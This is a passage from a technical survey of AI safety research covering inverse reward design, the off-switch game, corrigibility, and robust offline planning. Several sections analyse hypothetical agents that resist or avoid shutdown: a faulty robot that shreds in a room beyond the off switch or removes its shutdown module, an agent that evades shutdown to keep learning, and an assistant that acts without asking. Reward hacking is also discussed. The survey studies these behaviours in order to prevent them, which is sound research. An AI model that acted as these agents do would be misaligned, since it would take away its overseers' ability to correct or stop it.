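The posterior alone doesn't keep the robot out of lava. Suppose lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 are equally likely. The robot can reach its target by a detour worth 6 points or by a shortcut worth 10 points plus the weight of the one lava square on it. The average lava weight is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward values the shortcut at 10 and takes it, just as it would if it took a written weight of 0 literally. Averaging a plan's value over the possible rewards always gives the same result as evaluating the plan with the average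 reward, so the robot's uncertainty about the lava weight doesn't affect its choice.

If the robot instead judges each route by the worst of the three rewards, the short cut is worth 0 and the detour 6, so it takes the detour.

Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, also tried a less extreme rule, which multiplies the variance by a number someone has to choose and subtracts the result from the average reward. The variance of the lava weight here is about 67, so the robot takes the detour if that number is above 0.06 and drives through the lava if it is below.

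The robot can pick the worst candidate reward once for the whole route or separately at every step. Suppose lava is worth −10 and ice +10 under one candidate, and the values are reversed under another. A route that crosses one square of each is worth 0 under both candidates. But if the robot takes the minimum at each step, it values the route at −20, which is not the route's value under either candidate.

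This extra pessimism helped in Lavaland, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that it did so because the sample of rewards was limited. Suppose there are five unfamiliar terrains, and each sampled reward independently gives each terrain a bad weight with probability one third. Among 100 samples, every terrain is practically certain to have a bad weight in at least one sample, which is all the step-by-step rule requires. The chance that at least one sample gives all five terrains a bad weight is only about 34%.

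### Choosing a reference point

The result of worst-case planning over rewards also depends on where each reward has its zero, because the planner compares a route's value under one reward with its value under another. With a single reward, it doesn't matter which features count as zero, because the plan depends only on the differences in value between routes.

Suppose the designer replaces the feature "crosses lava" with "keeps off lava", which is 1 for the detour and 0 for the short cut, and gives it possible weights of +10, 0 and −10. Under each candidate reward, the detour's value minus the short cut's is the same as before. But the short cut is now worth 10 under every candidate, while the detour could be worth as little as −4, so the worst-case planner drives through the lava.

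To avoid this, the agent has to measure every candidate reward from a common reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three:

| Reference point | Behaviour it favours under great uncertainty | Route in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state is worth zero under every reward | Staying put | Detour |
| The average features from training are worth zero under every reward | Behaving as in training | Detour |
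| Each route is compared with the other routes available under the same reward | Taking a route that is never much worse than the alternatives | Short cut |

With the last reference point, the robot takes the short cut because a missed opportunity counts as a loss. The short cut is 6 points worse than the detour if lava is worth −10, but the detour is 14 points worse if lava is worth +10. The robot therefore risks the lava to avoid the larger possible loss.

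In Lavaland, the average features from training worked best as the default. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this was because the test maps resembled the training map, so the robot could usually find a familiar kind of route. They expect the best default to vary with the situation. Staying put, for example, is sensible on a lawn but not in the middle of a motorway, so a designer who can't specify the whole reward must still choose a safe default.

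### What the designer must still get right

A robot that avoids lava because it is unfamiliar will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The posterior does not distinguish between them, since neither appeared in training. Liampas observed this "blindness to success" in similar planners. The problem gets worse as the number of new things in the world grows, and if every route contains something new, a robot whose default is to stay put may never leave.

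The method also needs its candidate rewards to include one close to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that it would probably fail if the robot perceived terrain only as red, green and blue values. Suppose grass is pure green, lava is pure red, and targets are pure yellow, which is equal parts red and green. If the reward is a weighted sum of the three colours, a target must be worth as much as a square of grass and a square of lava together. Every candidate that values targets at 10 and grass at −2 therefore values lava at 12, so planning for the worst of these candidates still sends the robot into the lava.

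The model of the designer can be wrong too. It assumes that designers choose a reward only for the behaviour it produces in the training environment. If a designer foresaw lava and gave it a weight of −50, but the training map had no lava, the robot would ignore that weight. It could use the designer's foresight only if it knew that the designer had lava in mind.

The opposite problem arises when the proxy already produces bad behaviour in training. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, point out that IRD assumes the proxy is nearly optimal, and that the flawed proxies Pan and colleagues studied are not. If an IRD agent believed the designer had chosen average speed as the reward because of the behaviour it produced on the simulated motorway, it would conclude that the designer wanted cars to stop on the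 slip road.

Designers can provide more evidence by writing a separate reward for each of several environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) treats each reward as an observation and combines them. This approach made the task easier for designers and improved the results. Combining the rewards partly cancels out independent mistakes, but if the designer overlooked lava in every environment, the additional rewards add no information about it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their error model is simple and does not allow for systematic biases of this kind.

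Designers may also misunderstand how the world works. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) describe a robot that can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. Its supervisor has mixed up the switches, so any reward that looks right to the supervisor favours the unsafe one. They conclude that there may be no single reward that fits both the designer's beliefs and the real world, and that this rules out IRD. However, their example depends on rewarding the choice of switch. If the supervisor could reward reaching the safe state, a robot that knew which switch led there would press the correct one.

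Mechergui and Sreedharan propose that the agent infer which states the designer expects it to visit or avoid, look for a policy that meets all these expectations in the real world, and ask about the ones that prevent it from finding such a policy. On small grids, the agent asked between 1 and 14 questions on average and never violated an expectation. A simplified version of IRD violated between about 1 and 6 expectations per problem. This is weak evidence against IRD itself, because the simplified version had neither a posterior over rewards nor worst-case planning. The new method requires the agent to know the designer's mistaken model of the world. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) also uses questions to handle differences in how the user and the agent understand a task.

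### Asking the designer

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) lets the agent choose which questions to ask its designer. Its example is a program that buys airline tickets for someone who would pay 5 dollars to avoid a stopover and 3 dollars to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward until the program picks the best flight in the training set, a non-stop daytime flight for 7 dollars. She has forgotten to penalise overnight flights, but nothing in training reveals this, so the program later buys one because it is cheaper.

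IRD can't correct this, because it learns only that the 7-dollar flight is the best in the training set. An active learner offers her two rewards, one that would select a 6-dollar overnight flight and one that would select an 8-dollar daytime flight. She picks the second, which shows that she dislikes flying overnight.

The agent can learn much more if the designer also compares inferior options instead of only choosing the best. If there are ten possible proxies and the designer never makes mistakes, a single choice of the best has ten possible outcomes. Repeated comparisons can reveal the complete ranking, which has 3,628,800 possible orderings. Z(w) is also easy to compute when the designer chooses from a handful of rewards instead of an infinite number.

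The agent picks the question with the highest expected information gain, which is its uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the true reward. The subtraction matters because a designer who is indifferent between two options gives an unpredictable answer that reveals little. Mindermann and colleagues also tried questions in which the designer sets the weights of one or a few features, perhaps with sliders, while the agent fixes the rest.

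They tested the method on choices among 100 flights and on a ten-by-ten grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. Asking small questions outperformed ordinary IRD after as few as five answers, even when the agent picked the questions at random, and choosing them well improved the results further. In another test, the true reward included interactions between features. An agent that assumed no interactions became confident but performed badly in new environments, while one that allowed for them learned them from questions about simple linear rewards. So more answers helped only if the set of candidate rewards was broad enough to include such interactions.

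The tests used simulated designers, who made errors at exactly the rate and in the way the agent assumed. The results therefore do not show how well the method handles real people's mistakes. The agent also could not learn the weight of a feature that was absent from training, such as lava.

Liampas addresses the last problem by having the agent keep asking questions after deployment. The agent collects the environments it encounters into batches and asks a series of questions about each batch, and a person answers every question separately for each environment. The agent plans cautiously while it is uncertain. It adapted quickly to new features in simulated grids. However, the person has to keep answering, and the agent must be able to avoid serious harm until the answers arrive.

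Marklund and colleagues give another reason for an agent to keep asking the designer questions. Their lower bound on the information a safe reward must contain applies to any fixed reward that the agent derives from the designer's initial message. Interpreting that message more cleverly can't add information to it, but further questions and feedback can provide more. Marklund and colleagues don't establish when this would be enough to avert a catastrophe.

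### Recent extensions

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep the written reward but do not assume that it produced good behaviour in training. They add a correction that the agent learns from people's preferences. In each round, the agent trains on the current reward, and a person compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. A neural network then adjusts the correction to fit these comparisons.

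When a person's answer contradicts the written reward, the agent could either raise its score for the better behaviour or lower its score for the worse one, and the answer doesn't show which to do. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues penalise corrections to the better behaviour's score, so the agent mostly lowers the score of the worse one. They also penalise corrections where the written reward already matched the person's answer. Both penalties fade over time in case the assumptions behind them are wrong. When they removed the penalties, training became less stable, and the repaired reward scored some of the reference policy's mistakes too highly.

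They tested the method on simulated traffic, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, and on a grid where an agent waters tomatoes. In the insulin task they made health the true reward and cost the proxy, reversing the roles Pan and colleagues had assigned. The method matched or beat every alternative they tried, including learning a reward from preferences alone, and generally needed fewer comparisons. However, they generated the preferences from the true reward, with random errors of a known form. In the insulin task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually lowered true performance, so the repair had not removed every flaw.

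*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a set of plausible rewards, those sufficiently correlated with the true one. This method doesn't require a model of how designers make mistakes, but someone still has to decide how much correlation to assume.

Instructions to language-model agents raise the same problem. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) treats a user's prompt as the proxy and the user's intention as the true reward. The two differ because users leave out some requirements, some constraints they take for granted, and some alternatives they have rejected. An agent applying the idea behind IRD would consider what situation the user had in mind when writing the prompt, and would not assume an unforeseen action is allowed just because the prompt doesn't mention it.

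## Deferring to human correction when the agent's prior is wrong

A person who sees an agent about to do harm may have no time to answer its questions and may try to switch it off. An agent with a fixed reward usually has a reason to prevent this, because it gets no more reward once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes that designers remove this reason by making the agent unsure of its reward and having it treat a person's decision to switch it off as evidence about that reward.

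### The off-switch game

In this game, a robot is considering one action, which is worth U to a person. The person knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the person, for a payoff of U.
- It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person then either allows it, for a payoff of U, or switches the robot off, for a payoff of 0.

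The robot's goal is to maximise the person's utility. A rational person allows the action when its utility U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting for the person to decide is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)] to the robot, while deciding alone is worth max(E[U], 0). Waiting is never worth less than deciding alone, and it is worth strictly more if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

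*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses an example from Stuart Russell. A program is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for a traveller, and believes that the booking is worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with all values equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the program asks, there is a 60% chance that she approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. Asking is worth 8 more because it avoids the 40% chance of booking a hotel she dislikes, at an average loss of 20.

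The robot benefits from waiting only because the person's choice depends on U. If the robot thought the switch was triggered at random, waiting would never be better than the best of its other options.

### Human error and overconfidence

The benefit of asking shrinks as the program becomes more confident. If the program believes the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, booking outright is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. Suppose the traveller gives the wrong answer with probability ε, perhaps because she misjudges what she wants or the program mishears her. She blocks some good bookings and approves some bad ones, so asking is worth only 40.5 − 41ε. When ε is above about 1.2%, the program does better, by its own estimate, if it books without asking.

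| Program's belief about the hotel's value | Booking outright | Asking, with no errors | Error rate above which the program stops asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) show in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* that five numbers determine the best choice for any belief and any pattern of errors: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the person's chance of deciding correctly in each case.

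Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a Boltzmann-rational person, who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of waiting is then

Δ = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction).

The slope measures how quickly the person's probability of allowing the action rises with U. A correction is a decision that overrules what the robot would have done alone. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if those corrections were unrelated to U. The first term offsets this loss when the robot is uncertain and the person's choices follow U closely. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler's choices carry little information, so the car should not give the toddler an off switch.

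Designers could make a robot defer more by making it less certain than the evidence warrants, but in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Additional uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot's uncertainty comes from machine-learning models trained on a person's preferences, and the original results on deference still hold.

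The prior therefore matters as soon as people can make mistakes. Suppose the traveller errs 5% of the time and the true range of values is −40 to 60, but the program believes it is −10 to 90. The program books without asking and earns 10 on average, although asking would have earned 16.7. Neth argues that this undermines the original motivation for the game. Designers wanted the agent to defer because they could not specify the right reward, but specifying the right prior over rewards is presumably just as hard. Hearing the answer before deciding would not help an overconfident program either. Even with an error rate of 2%, this program would book the hotel whatever the traveller said.

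Neth also questions whether real agents will want to learn at all. The argument for asking the human assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may avoid information because the information might mislead it. Cautious planning, which inverse reward design uses to keep a robot out of lava, can therefore weaken the incentive to ask.

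### When to follow an order

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives a series of orders and can choose whether to follow each one. The robot uses the orders to estimate the person's preferences, then takes the action that looks best under that estimate. They measure its "autonomy advantage", the extra reward it earns compared with a robot that follows every order.

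If the robot's models are correct, it does at least as well on average as a blindly obedient robot, and it does better unless the person is perfectly rational. Its eventual advantage is larger when the person makes more mistakes, but it also takes longer to learn from that person's orders. As it learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are best.

A robot's behaviour with a wrong model depends partly on how it estimates preferences. One method uses the average of the posterior, which is optimal if the prior and the model of the person are right. Another, maximum likelihood, ignores the prior and picks the preferences that make the orders so far most probable. Milli and colleagues prove that a maximum-likelihood robot follows its first order if it can represent preferences under which that order is best, provided the cap on the size of the estimated weights is generous.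 A robot that uses the posterior average may refuse the same order because of its prior.

A wrong β in the Boltzmann model only rescales the weights that a maximum-likelihood robot estimates, so it does not change what the robot does. A robot that uses the posterior average may choose differently, because a wrong β changes how strongly the orders count against the prior.

Neither method works if the robot cannot represent what the person wants. For example, a coffee machine might assume that its owner's enjoyment either rises or falls steadily with the strength of the coffee. If she orders medium, the machine treats the order as a mistake, because no preference in its model makes medium better than both weak and strong.

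Milli and colleagues simulated robots with too few or too many features in their model of preferences. Robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could earn less than a blindly obedient robot. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient than they needed to be, but eventually gained the full advantage of acting autonomously. A designer who is unsure which features matter should therefore include more of them.

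A trial period can expose a model with missing features. In the simulations, the robot obeyed its first ten orders. It estimated the person's preferences from each order alone and checked whether that estimate would have led it to choose the action ordered. A robot with the right features should nearly always pass this check. If the robot failed too often, it obeyed every later order as well. This raised the reward of robots with missing features and did not reduce the reward of the others. The simulated people had the kind of noise the robot assumed, so the results don't show how reliable the check is when people have systematic biases.

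### A sign error that orders cannot correct

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen if the error is in the agent's reward function. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a person and a robot share a reward that only the person knows. The off-switch game is one CIRL game.

We can picture Carey's abstract game as a robot clearing out an office. The robot can put the owner's old papers in a box, which is worth 1, or shred them, which is worth 2 − 52θ. The parameter θ is 0 if she does not need the papers and 1 if she does, with equal probability, so shredding is worth either 2 or −50. Only the owner knows θ, but the robot has the correct prior over it and treats her orders as almost always right.

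The robot's reward function is correct with 90% probability. With 10% probability, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, and the robot values shredding at 2 + 52θ. The faulty robot then values shredding at either 2 or 54, and prefers it to boxing in both cases. It can learn about θ from an order to box the papers, but no belief about θ would make it obey.

In 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of cases, the faulty robot shreds papers that the owner needs. This contributes 0.05 × (−50) = −2.5 to the expected value. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other 95% of cases contribute at most 1.9. The owner therefore loses on average, whatever orders she gives.

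An off switch beside the shredder does not help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey it, because switching off is worth 0 and the faulty robot expects at least 2 from carrying on. If the designer instead hard-codes the robot to stop when told to, the owner can order it to box the papers, then switch it off if it goes to the shredder anyway. A working robot then earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9.

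The override stops working if the robot can avoid the switch. Suppose another shredder is in a room where the owner cannot reach the switch. The faulty robot goes there because it knows she might otherwise stop it, and the expected loss is again 2.5. A robot could also avoid the override by removing the part that carries out the shutdown order or by building a helper without a switch.

Carey considers two ways to change the robot's reward so that it doesn't avoid the switch. The first is a large reward for shutting down. A working robot then shuts down too, so the owner gets nothing.

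The second is utility indifference, in which the robot receives as much utility for shutting down as it would have expected from continuing. Carey tests a simple version that sets the compensation once the robot has reached the switch. This works if avoiding the switch lowers the robot's utility even slightly. But the robot avoids the switch if doing so brings a small gain, for example because it can use the switch's parts for something else. If the robot is kept exactly indifferent at all times, its utility doesn't determine what it chooses. If the owner's wishes break every tie, the robot defers whenever its actions affect the chance of a shutdown, which leaves it little autonomy.

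Carey chose the size of the loss in this game. If shredding needed papers lost the owner less than 29 points, the owner could expect to gain even without an override. So the example shows that uncertainty about θ gives no protection against an error outside θ, but not how often faulty agents will do net harm.

### Whether a broader prior would help

Making the robot unsure about the sign as well would work in Carey's game. Suppose the robot assumes that the owner gives the wrong order 1% of the time, and she orders it to box the papers. That order is 99 times as likely if shredding would lose 50 points as it is under any of the other possibilities. A single order is then enough to make the robot obey, as long as it initially gave the minus sign a probability of more than about 1.1%.

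Carey answers that the designer would have to anticipate every error that could matter. A robot that was unsure of the sign could still have the wrong discount factor, for example, or a false model of what its actions do. Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, so the designer has to choose approximations that still let the agent learn whatever turns out to be important. The code must also be free of bugs. If the sign error were in the part of the program that compares plans, the robot could have a perfect posterior and still choose the worst plan.

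A trial period would not catch every such error. Carey describes a robot whose software treats a good action and a bad action as the same action. When the robot acts for itself, it always performs the bad one. During the trial, the person always orders the good one. The robot passes because its software does not distinguish the two actions, so it predicts every order correctly. It then performs the bad action indefinitely, which means that if the good action were shutting down, the robot would never shut down.

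Carey concludes that the off switch should depend on as little of the system as possible. He proposes a small module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that detects shutdown commands and can override the rest of the agent. The agent must have no incentive to remove or bypass the module, and some small incentive to keep it, even if the agent's reward, prior or list of actions is wrong. He thinks such a system is feasible within the CIRL framework but does not provide one.

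The case for deriving deference from uncertainty is therefore strongest when designers can list the likely errors and people's orders are reliable. It is weakest for unforeseen errors, which are the main reason to have an off switch.

### Fully updated deference

An agent's uncertainty also tends to disappear as it learns. In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore argues that deference depends on both how accurate the agent's uncertainty is and where the agent can get its information.

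The problem of fully updated deference is a more developed form of this objection. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a response from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to the research programme of Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

Suppose an agent believes that people want one of three goals, each equally likely, and that pursuing the wrong one is worth nothing. It can score 100 points by pursuing the right goal, while people acting without it would score 60.

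| Agent's option | Value it expects |
|---|---|
| Pick a goal now and pursue it | 33 |
| Accept shutdown and leave people to pursue the right goal | 60 |
| Avoid shutdown, observe people until it knows the right goal, then pursue it | 100 |

The agent would accept shutdown if it had only the first two options. The third option gives it a reason to study people without obeying them. It can resist before it has finished learning, because it can foresee that it will learn.

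If the right goal is one of the three on the agent's list and the agent learns correctly, people gain by letting it run. But if the right goal is missing, the agent still settles on one of the three and expects 100 points, although the result may be worthless. People's protests can only change how likely it thinks each of the three is. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI is trying to satisfy human preferences and is unsure what they are, but it is unsure only about the colour, not about whether humans want the paperclips.

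Designers cannot make an agent defer to correction by giving it uncertainty about people's goal that no observation could resolve. If nothing people do reveals their goal, then pressing the switch doesn't reveal it either, so the agent has no reason to treat the press as a correction.

Uncertainty may still be useful despite this argument. An agent with a lot left to learn from people may accept correction for a long time, and its designers could use that time to improve its prior. But they would need to finish before the agent learned enough to stop deferring, and an agent that planned far ahead might resist the change.

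### When the human and the agent know different things

Even an agent with a correct prior may bypass a rational person if each of them has information the other lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that helps someone delete files. Her operating system is either version 1.0 or 2.0, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The code for deleting the files is either legacy or modern, with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has the following values, and not running it is worth 0.

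| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for her decision, she allows the code on version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average, and stops it on version 1.0, where it is worth −1. The average payoff is 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. She then knows that any code she is asked about is modern, and the average payoff rises to 1.75.

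Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows. When each knows something the other doesn't, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the best plan is for the assistant to always defer if the person sees only the first digit of the version number, but to run one of the two types of code without asking if she sees the whole number. Giving the assistant less information can also make it defer less, and so can letting it send her a limited number of messages. If it can tell her everything it has observed, always deferring is optimal again.

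Avoiding oversight in these games benefits the person as long as the shared payoffs reflect what she wants. The same policy can do harm if the assistant has the wrong payoffs. If legacy code on version 2.0 loses 10 points instead of 1, an assistant that still runs legacy code without asking gets an average payoff of −0.5, even though she might have known about the danger. Garber and colleagues assume a single decision, human feedback that doesn't reduce the payoff, and a shared understanding of the game, and they leave open how often such situations arise in practice. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) also studies people and agents that each hold private information, but with oversight that reduces the payoff.

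### Making deference independent of the prior

Several recent proposals try to make an agent accept correction without relying on its uncertainty about people's preferences. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch game result assumes an agent that already tries to maximise human utility, which nobody knows how to guarantee. It instead offers a way to transform any goal into one under which the agent accepts updates.

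Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Together with some other conditions, this implies that an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose an agent would earn 5 points if someone shut it down tonight and 8 if it ran until tomorrow. Disabling its shutdown switch would make the longer run more likely, but the agent ignores that change, so it would not give up even a small number of points to disable the switch. By the same reasoning, an agent might still disable the switch if doing so earned it slightly more over every length of run, the difficulty Carey found with utility indifference.

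*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) separates deference from the task. The agent has five utility functions, covering deference, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and the task. Their weights are far enough apart that the safety terms outweigh the task reward even when the agent estimates them imperfectly. A sign error in the task reward would therefore not give the agent a reason to resist shutdown, but one in the deference term still could. The designer therefore has to get the deference term right, along with the agent's ability to recognise a shutdown command.

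## Planning for the worst case over a set of models

A person can stop a harmful plan only if they foresee the harm, and the agent's forecast may make the plan look excellent. Suppose the parcel robot compares 100 routes through the building that would each earn 5 points, and its transition model's prediction for each route has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The model will predict about 7.5 points for the best-looking route, and the robot will take it and earn 5. Real routes differ in value, so the robot may also reject a good route that it judges accurately in favour of a dangerous one that it overrates. Selecting plans by a flawed reward has the same effect, but here the error is in the forecast rather than the reward.

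*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) calls this problem model exploitation. An agent that keeps acting in the world has some protection, because it tries the overrated route, sees the result and corrects its model. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent lacks this protection because it learns from a fixed set of records, such as logs of human driving, and cannot try anything during training. Its model becomes less reliable the further a plan goes beyond what the records cover, and a planner that searches widely will find places where the model's errors make a plan look better than it is.

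*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty for Efficient Offline World Model* (2026) shows the effect with a learned model of a four-legged robot. A policy trained in the model without a safeguard earned more imagined reward than one trained with a safeguard, but it visited states where the model was more uncertain.

### Penalising uncertainty

The usual safeguard dates from 2020. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train the agent on a reduced reward:

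r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a).

Here u(s, a) is an upper limit on the model's error in predicting the next state, and λ converts that error into points. A wrong prediction matters only through the value of the states that follow. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, two states can differ in value by at most 100 points, so λ is 0.99 × 100 = 99. With this λ, a policy's return in the model after the penalty is never higher than its return in the real world.

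Yu and colleagues also prove that the resulting policy's return is at least any other policy's return minus twice the penalty that other policy accumulates. The policy that produced the records stays in situations the records cover, so it accumulates little penalty, and the agent should roughly match or beat it.

The proof holds only if u is never below the model's actual error, and nobody can check that without knowing how the world works. The theoretical λ also makes the penalty severe. An error of one percentage point reduces the reward by 0.99 points, almost the maximum for any step. In practice, Yu and colleagues train several neural networks on the same records, set u to the largest spread of outcomes that any of them predicts, and tune λ instead of using the theoretical value. They acknowledge that this estimate of the error has no guarantee.

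Kidambi and colleagues use a hard boundary instead of a soft penalty. They divide state–action pairs into known ones, where they can guarantee that the model's error is small, and unknown ones. In the agent's model, every unknown pair leads to a state called HALT, where the agent stays forever and collects a large negative reward. The agent falls furthest short of the best policy for the real environment when that policy would soon reach an unknown pair. A soft penalty lets an agent pass briefly through uncertain pairs and return to known ones.

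In one test by Yu and colleagues, the records came from a simulated four-legged "ant" learning to run straight ahead, and the new task was to run at an angle of 30 degrees. With the penalty, the average return was 2,531, compared with 2,312 for the best run in the records and 14 for the original algorithm, which has no penalty. On 12 standard datasets, the penalised method scored higher than the original in 11. The exception was a set of records for a one-legged hopper, where the penalised method scored 24, the original scored 56, and simply imitating the records scored 112.

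*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, still presents such penalties as a common approach to offline learning with a model, and *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies one to real robots. Their weak point is still the uncertainty estimate. Networks trained on the same records can all make similar wrong predictions, and *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) notes that inaccurate estimates often lower performance. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) instead uses the estimate to cut off simulated runs when they enter a region of high uncertainty.

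Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, question whether a penalty is needed. They consider an agent that will pull one of two levers 100 times. It has records only of the first lever, which gives 1 point half the time. With a large enough penalty, the agent pulls the first lever every time and earns about 50 points, even if the second always gives a point. Another agent pulls the second lever ten times and then keeps to the better one. It earns about 90 points if the second lever gives a point 90% of the time, and about 46 if it does so 10% of the time. Trying the unknown lever is a good bet here because a bad pull does no lasting damage.

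NEUBAY trains an agent to do well on average over an ensemble of 100 models and to adapt as it learns which model is right. On 12 datasets of simulated running and hopping, scored so that 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour, it averaged 80.1, compared with 70.3 for MOPO and 83.6 for the best cautious method. Adding a heavy penalty to NEUBAY cut its average to 57.4, while a light one made almost no difference. But in maze tasks with narrow datasets, NEUBAY averaged 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best cautious method that used a model.

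NEUBAY also limits its reliance on its models, ending a simulated run when their predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the records. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment. This is common in the field, but a designer who cannot experiment could not do it.

### The robust Markov decision process

A more direct approach is to list every transition model that might be true and choose the policy with the best worst case:

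max over π of [ min over P in 𝒫 of J(π, P) ].

The collection 𝒫 is called the uncertainty set, and a decision problem with such a set is a robust Markov decision process. In *DR-SAC*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to 2005 papers by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui. Ni and colleagues describe the uncertainty penalty as a softened version of this idea. The set stays fixed while the agent plans, whereas infra-Bayesian agents update their sets of hypotheses as they learn.

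Let V(s) be the discounted reward that the agent can secure from state s onwards, whichever model in the set is true. It satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′)V(s′) ].

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and 𝒫(s, a) contains the probabilities that the set allows after action a in state s. Without the minimum, this is the ordinary Bellman equation, which planners solve by guessing V, computing the right-hand side, and using the result as the next guess. The same procedure works with the minimum. Each pass multiplies the largest error in V by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9, fifty passes leave at most about 0.5% of the original error.

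Suppose the robot chooses once between a short cut, which earns 10 points if a gate is open and nothing if it is locked, and the corridor, which always earns 7. The robot's best estimate, its nominal model, is that the gate is open 90% of the time.

| Lowest probability of an open gate in the set | Worst-case value of the short cut | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 9 | Short cut |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | Short cut |
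| 0.60 | 6 | Corridor |

The nominal model and the rewards are the same in every row, so the robot's behaviour depends on which set of models the designer chooses. A robot that keeps to the corridor loses 2 points a trip if the gate is open 90% of the time, while one that takes the short cut loses 1 point a trip if the gate is open 60% of the time.

Data can help set the limit. If the gate was open on nine of the first ten trips, the Wilson 95% confidence interval starts at about 0.60, so the robot should use the corridor. If it was open on 27 of the first thirty, the interval starts at about 0.74, and the robot should take the short cut. But a robot that keeps to the corridor after its tenth trip never gets the other twenty observations of the gate. The interval also accounts only for chance variation in the sample, so it gives no protection if the porter starts locking the gate at weekends.

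Researchers often define the set as all the models within some KL divergence ε of the nominal one. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, use a known identity to reduce the inner minimum to a search for a single number η:

min E_p[V] = max over η > 0 of { −(1/η) log E_p̂[e^{−ηV}] − ε/η },

where p̂ is the nominal model. The worst model in the set multiplies the nominal probability of each next state by e^{−ηV(s′)} and rescales, which shifts probability towards bad outcomes. In the gate example, ε = 0.09 allows the probability to fall to about 0.75 and ε = 0.31 allows it to fall to 0.60. The robot changes its mind at ε ≈ 0.154, a threshold that few designers would guess.

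No model in such a set can give probability to an event that the nominal model rules out, because the divergence would be infinite. If the nominal model gives a wet floor zero probability, so does every model in the set, however large ε is. *ORVIT* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2026) states that, in general, worst-case planning guarantees a minimum level of performance when the true environment lies within the set. The designer no longer has to say how probable each model is, but must still include the true one.

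### Rectangular sets

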